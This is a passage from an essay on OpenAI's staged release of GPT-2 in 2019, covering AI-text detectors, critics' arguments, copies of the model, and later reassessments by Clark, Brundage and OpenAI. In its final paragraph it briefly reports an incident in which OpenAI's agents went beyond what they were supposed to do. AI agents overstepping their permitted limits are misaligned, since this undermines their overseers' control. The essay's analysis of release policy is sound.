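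That is as good as the last row of the table, even though the detectors miss more texts than OpenAI's standard would allow. In 2019 OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew, but the best detectors have become more accurate on text written entirely by a model. The evidence on newer material is less certain. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram considered human. If those flags were all errors, only about two thirds of flags would be correct at that rate, but Desai and colleagues point out that some of the flagged articles may have been synthetic.

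OpenAI's 2019 detector does poorly on text from newer models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 newer models condense scientific abstracts into notes and then write them out again. When set to flag 1% of human abstracts, the detector caught a median of 0.1% of the rewritten ones, fewer than the 1% it would have caught by flagging texts at random.

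In the same study, an earlier version of Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but its miss rate varied widely by model. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026. If 1% of abstracts were Muse-Glimmer rewrites, about nine in ten flagged abstracts would be rewrites, but passing the detector would lower an abstract's chance of being one only from 1% to 0.8%.

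## How the staged release was judged afterwards

A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never arrives, so the lack of evidence that GPT-2 did much harm does not settle whether OpenAI was right to hold it back. Researchers began arguing about the decision within a day of the February announcement. OpenAI and some people who had shaped the release were still revising their accounts of it years later.

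### The dispute in 2019

In February, OpenAI introduced its list of misuses with the words "We can also imagine" and offered little evidence for them beyond sample texts. This lack of evidence was the core of Rao's complaint that the lab had not shown the model to be dangerous. Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, replied with a concrete scenario in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support, because GPT-2 could write any number of short comments for any cause without the repetition that had exposed the fake net neutrality comments of 2017.

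Eight months later, Weiss did almost exactly this to the consultation in Idaho, using the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had published on the first day. His experiment supports Zelikman's prediction but counts against the remedy Zelikman was defending, because withholding the larger models did nothing to stop him.

Other critics suspected a publicity stunt. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that the reaction among academic specialists was largely negative. He said they thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be keeping it secret to generate hype. Howard agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a bigger version of an earlier model, but thought that showing what was now possible mattered more than technical novelty.

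Suspicion about OpenAI's motives is harder to answer, because calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had also released Grover in stages. He applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Zelikman thought the attention was useful because he wanted new laws and doubted that legislators would act without it.

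The most practical objection was that OpenAI had kept the model from people who wanted to build defences. Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, made this case in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). He wanted researchers to have the weights because a program that writes fake news can, with some further training, become good at detecting it. His team gave its largest model to more than 30 research groups. He complained that OpenAI had let journalists try its best model while initially offering researchers a demo of a weaker one.

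OpenAI's later work supports only part of this argument. Its November detector was built on RoBERTa and trained on GPT-2's text, which did not require GPT-2's weights, and OpenAI had published samples from all four model sizes in May. However, researchers needed the weights to fine-tune the model or try other sampling methods, and detectors struggled with text produced in those ways.

OpenAI responded by sharing the larger models under a non-commercial agreement with its four research partners, including a group at the University of Oregon that studied bias. Most other researchers had to wait for the public releases. This was a disadvantage for OpenAI too, because Zellers's team and two students at Brown University had wanted to study GPT-2 but built their own models when they could not get the access they needed.

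### How hard it was to copy GPT-2

If anyone could reproduce the model in a few weeks, holding it back would achieve little. Howard estimated the cost of training it from what OpenAI had said about GPT-2's predecessor. Renting 80 graphics processors for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Buying eight and training the model over ten months would cost around $20,000.

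He expected that copying the model would take at least a couple of months, which would give people time to prepare. However, he pointed out that a price of $100,000 would stop small organisations but not a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, the attacker he feared most. His conclusion about whether OpenAI should release the model was "Frankly, I don't know."

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He had used about as much computing power as OpenAI. He then acknowledged in his *Addendum* (2019) that his model was much weaker than OpenAI's, and gave its perplexity on three standard sets of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A score of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally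 likely words.

| Test text | OpenAI's full GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (final words of long passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model's text generation was even as dangerous as that of the smallest GPT-2. A published paper and enough hardware did not guarantee a working copy, since small differences in training had ruined this one. But Leahy believed that he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix.

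He decided against publishing. OpenAI staff had talked to him about misuse, but he was more persuaded by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the risks of advanced AI. The researcher thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, and that the important thing was to establish a habit of caution before more dangerous systems arrived.

Other developers also limited what they released. In its August post, OpenAI reported that the AI company Hugging Face and the Grover team had adopted similar staged releases, and that the start-up AI21 Labs had published only a small version of its model. NVIDIA published the code for its 8.3-billion-parameter model but not the weights. OpenAI concluded that "Coordination is difficult, but possible", and noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size.

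That changed two days later, on 22 August, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two students at Brown, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 that did slightly worse than OpenAI's on most tests but better than the 774M model. Google had given them the computing power for free, as it had Leahy, because it wanted researchers to train large models on its chips. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model of 1.6 billion parameters that was easier than GPT-2 to steer towards a chosen style.

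People who had called GPT-2 easy to copy were therefore right that several groups could do it, but a comparable model still took six months to become publicly available. During that time OpenAI depended on the restraint of other groups, any one of which could have ended the delay by releasing its model. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication.

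Once some models were out, developers could use them to justify releasing others. The Grover team published its largest model in full that September. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues explained that other large language models were now public, so they "figured that there is little harm". They were judging the release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it added to that of models already public. This is reasonable for a lab deciding late, but if a whole field follows the same rule, nobody assesses the combined risk of the releases, and only the first developer to publish has to justify the full risk. OpenAI's comparison of each GPT-2 model with the last had the same flaw.

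### Caution as practice

Many of OpenAI's defenders cared less about GPT-2 than about the models that would follow it. Zelikman called it "a good toy example", with real but limited consequences, that the field could use to work out rules for harder cases. Clark made a similar argument to MIT Technology Review in August, saying that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was producing one.

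This argument withstands most of the objections, because practising a staged release can be useful even if the model isn't dangerous. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told the same magazine that staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. However, if people conclude that OpenAI raised a false alarm, they may take the next warning less seriously.

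### Clark's second thoughts

Clark and Brundage both helped write OpenAI's 2019 report on the release, so neither is a neutral judge of it. Clark has since become the more critical of the two. In June 2024, he looked back on the release after five years in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter. He had by then left OpenAI for a rival company, Anthropic.

He found that everything on OpenAI's February list had happened, but mostly much later and with far better models. The effects had so far been less serious than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been mass-producing low-grade web pages to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

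Clark said this happened partly because he and his colleagues had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model. Few organisations have OpenAI's skill and money, and misuse spread when companies offered simple interfaces that anyone could operate. He also accepted the complaint about evidence. OpenAI had warned, for instance, that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others, but it hadn't run an experiment to test this.

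He also suspected that OpenAI's caution had backfired, because breaking with the custom of publishing everything had provoked people into building copies to prove it wrong. He thought there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply released the model. Leahy similarly said that the mystery around GPT-2 had made copying it more appealing. But publishing the full model in February would not have reduced access, since anyone planning misuse would have had the original six months before the Brown version appeared.

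Clark's strongest point is that GPT-2 quickly became much cheaper to train. He took a public estimate that training it had cost about $50,000 in 2019, and calculated that it would cost about $250 in 2024, a 200-fold fall. He wrote that "you cannot control a technology" that gets cheaper that fast. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of a "GPT-2 class" model at around $20, though he did not say which of the four sizes he meant.

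When the price falls this much, no one can keep a model scarce permanently. The fall in price is a weaker argument against delaying the full model by nine months, as OpenAI eventually did, because the cost still mattered a good deal over that period.

Clark drew lessons from GPT-2 for AI policy more broadly. Because forecasters can be right about a danger but wrong about its timing and severity, he became wary of strict rules based on one predicted future. He increasingly disagreed with ideas such as licensing AI developers and restricting openly released models, and warned that governments seldom give back powers they have gained. He still supported the February post's recommendation that governments systematically track what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

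### OpenAI and Brundage in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI judged the staged release more harshly than Clark had. It wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, and had thought the only way to prepare was to treat current systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, as it did with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, in which the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it called iterative deployment.

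The key sentence exists in two versions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025) quotes one that refers to "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" and says that OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The post now has "outsized caution" and "initially didn't release". OpenAI probably edited it within days, since Brundage's reply that week quoted "disproportionate" while press reports of the reply quoted "outsized". The new wording corrects the claim that OpenAI never released the model, but leaves the judgement on its caution much the same.

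Brundage rejected that judgement. He wrote that the incremental release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said none of it had depended on expecting a sudden leap to AGI. He conceded that releasing GPT-2 at once would probably have been fine, but asked what evidence had existed beforehand that the caution was disproportionate.

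The documents from 2019 mostly support him. None of the misuse OpenAI listed in February depended on how AGI might arrive. OpenAI's later account has some basis, since Clark's remark to MIT Technology Review shows that practising for AGI was part of the purpose, at least for him. But OpenAI was wrong to treat that practice as a sign that it had expected a leap, because a lab that expects gradual progress has just as much reason to practise on weaker models first.

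Brundage was also right to separate what OpenAI could have known at the time from how things turned out. Suppose a lab sees a 5% chance that immediate release would cause 100 units of harm, and that a delay would prevent the harm but lose 3 units of benefit from research and applications. The expected harm is 5 units, so the delay is worthwhile, even though 19 times out of 20 immediate release would have been harmless and critics could call the delay a waste. These figures are invented, and OpenAI published no such estimate. Anyone who thinks determined attackers would have built their own model should assume that a delay would prevent much less harm.

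Mowshowitz defended the caution on similar grounds, writing that the concerns "look silly now, but that's hindsight". He added that iterative deployment is meant to test a model while it can still be turned off, and that this had happened with GPT-2. That is only partly true, because OpenAI could withhold the next size but could not recall the ones already on other people's computers.

Brundage was more worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which, in future, "concerns are alarmist" unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another. GPT-2 met the condition of small changes better than most of its successors have,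 since each version was only two or three times as large as the one before.

### What became of the method

OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an interface instead of releasing it in stages. This removed the main conflict of 2019, because outside researchers could study the model without receiving a copy. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as the full GPT-2 and took over 100 times as much computing power to train, so a student with free credits could not easily reproduce it.

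The term "staged release" remained in use but became vaguer. *Staged release*, a post on an online forum, says that for models behind an interface it can also mean starting with a few users or disabling features such as fine-tuning at first. According to the post, this probably adds little when a new model is only slightly better than existing ones and the company already tests and monitors it well, but it is more important for companies that do those things badly.

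OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker would try the same. They reported that it still did worse than o3, a model OpenAI offered only through its own services, and that it added little to what other openly available models could do. In 2019, OpenAI had left most of the fine-tuning for misuse to a partner and had measured whether the output resembled propaganda. The 2025 test came much closer to measuring how much harm an attacker could do, but it again relied on marginal risk, measured against other developers' open models.

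OpenAI's view of caution has since shifted again. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind* and wrote that the next few years would probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones. He said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". That goes further than in 2019, when the lab withheld a model it had already trained. It is also in tension with the 2025 post, in which OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an outdated belief in sudden leaps.

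The suspicion that OpenAI's warnings are publicity has also returned. Thickstun, in *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*, compares OpenAI's recent warnings about its own AI agents to the GPT-2 announcement, and points out that telling investors a system is dangerous also tells them it is powerful. The comparison holds for the motive, since OpenAI has far more money at stake now than in 2019, but it is weaker on the evidence. In 2019 OpenAI was warning about misuse it imagined, while Pachocki describes an incident involving Hugging Face in which OpenAI's agents had already gone beyond what they were supposed to do. Someone outside OpenAI can also check this story, since it involves another company.
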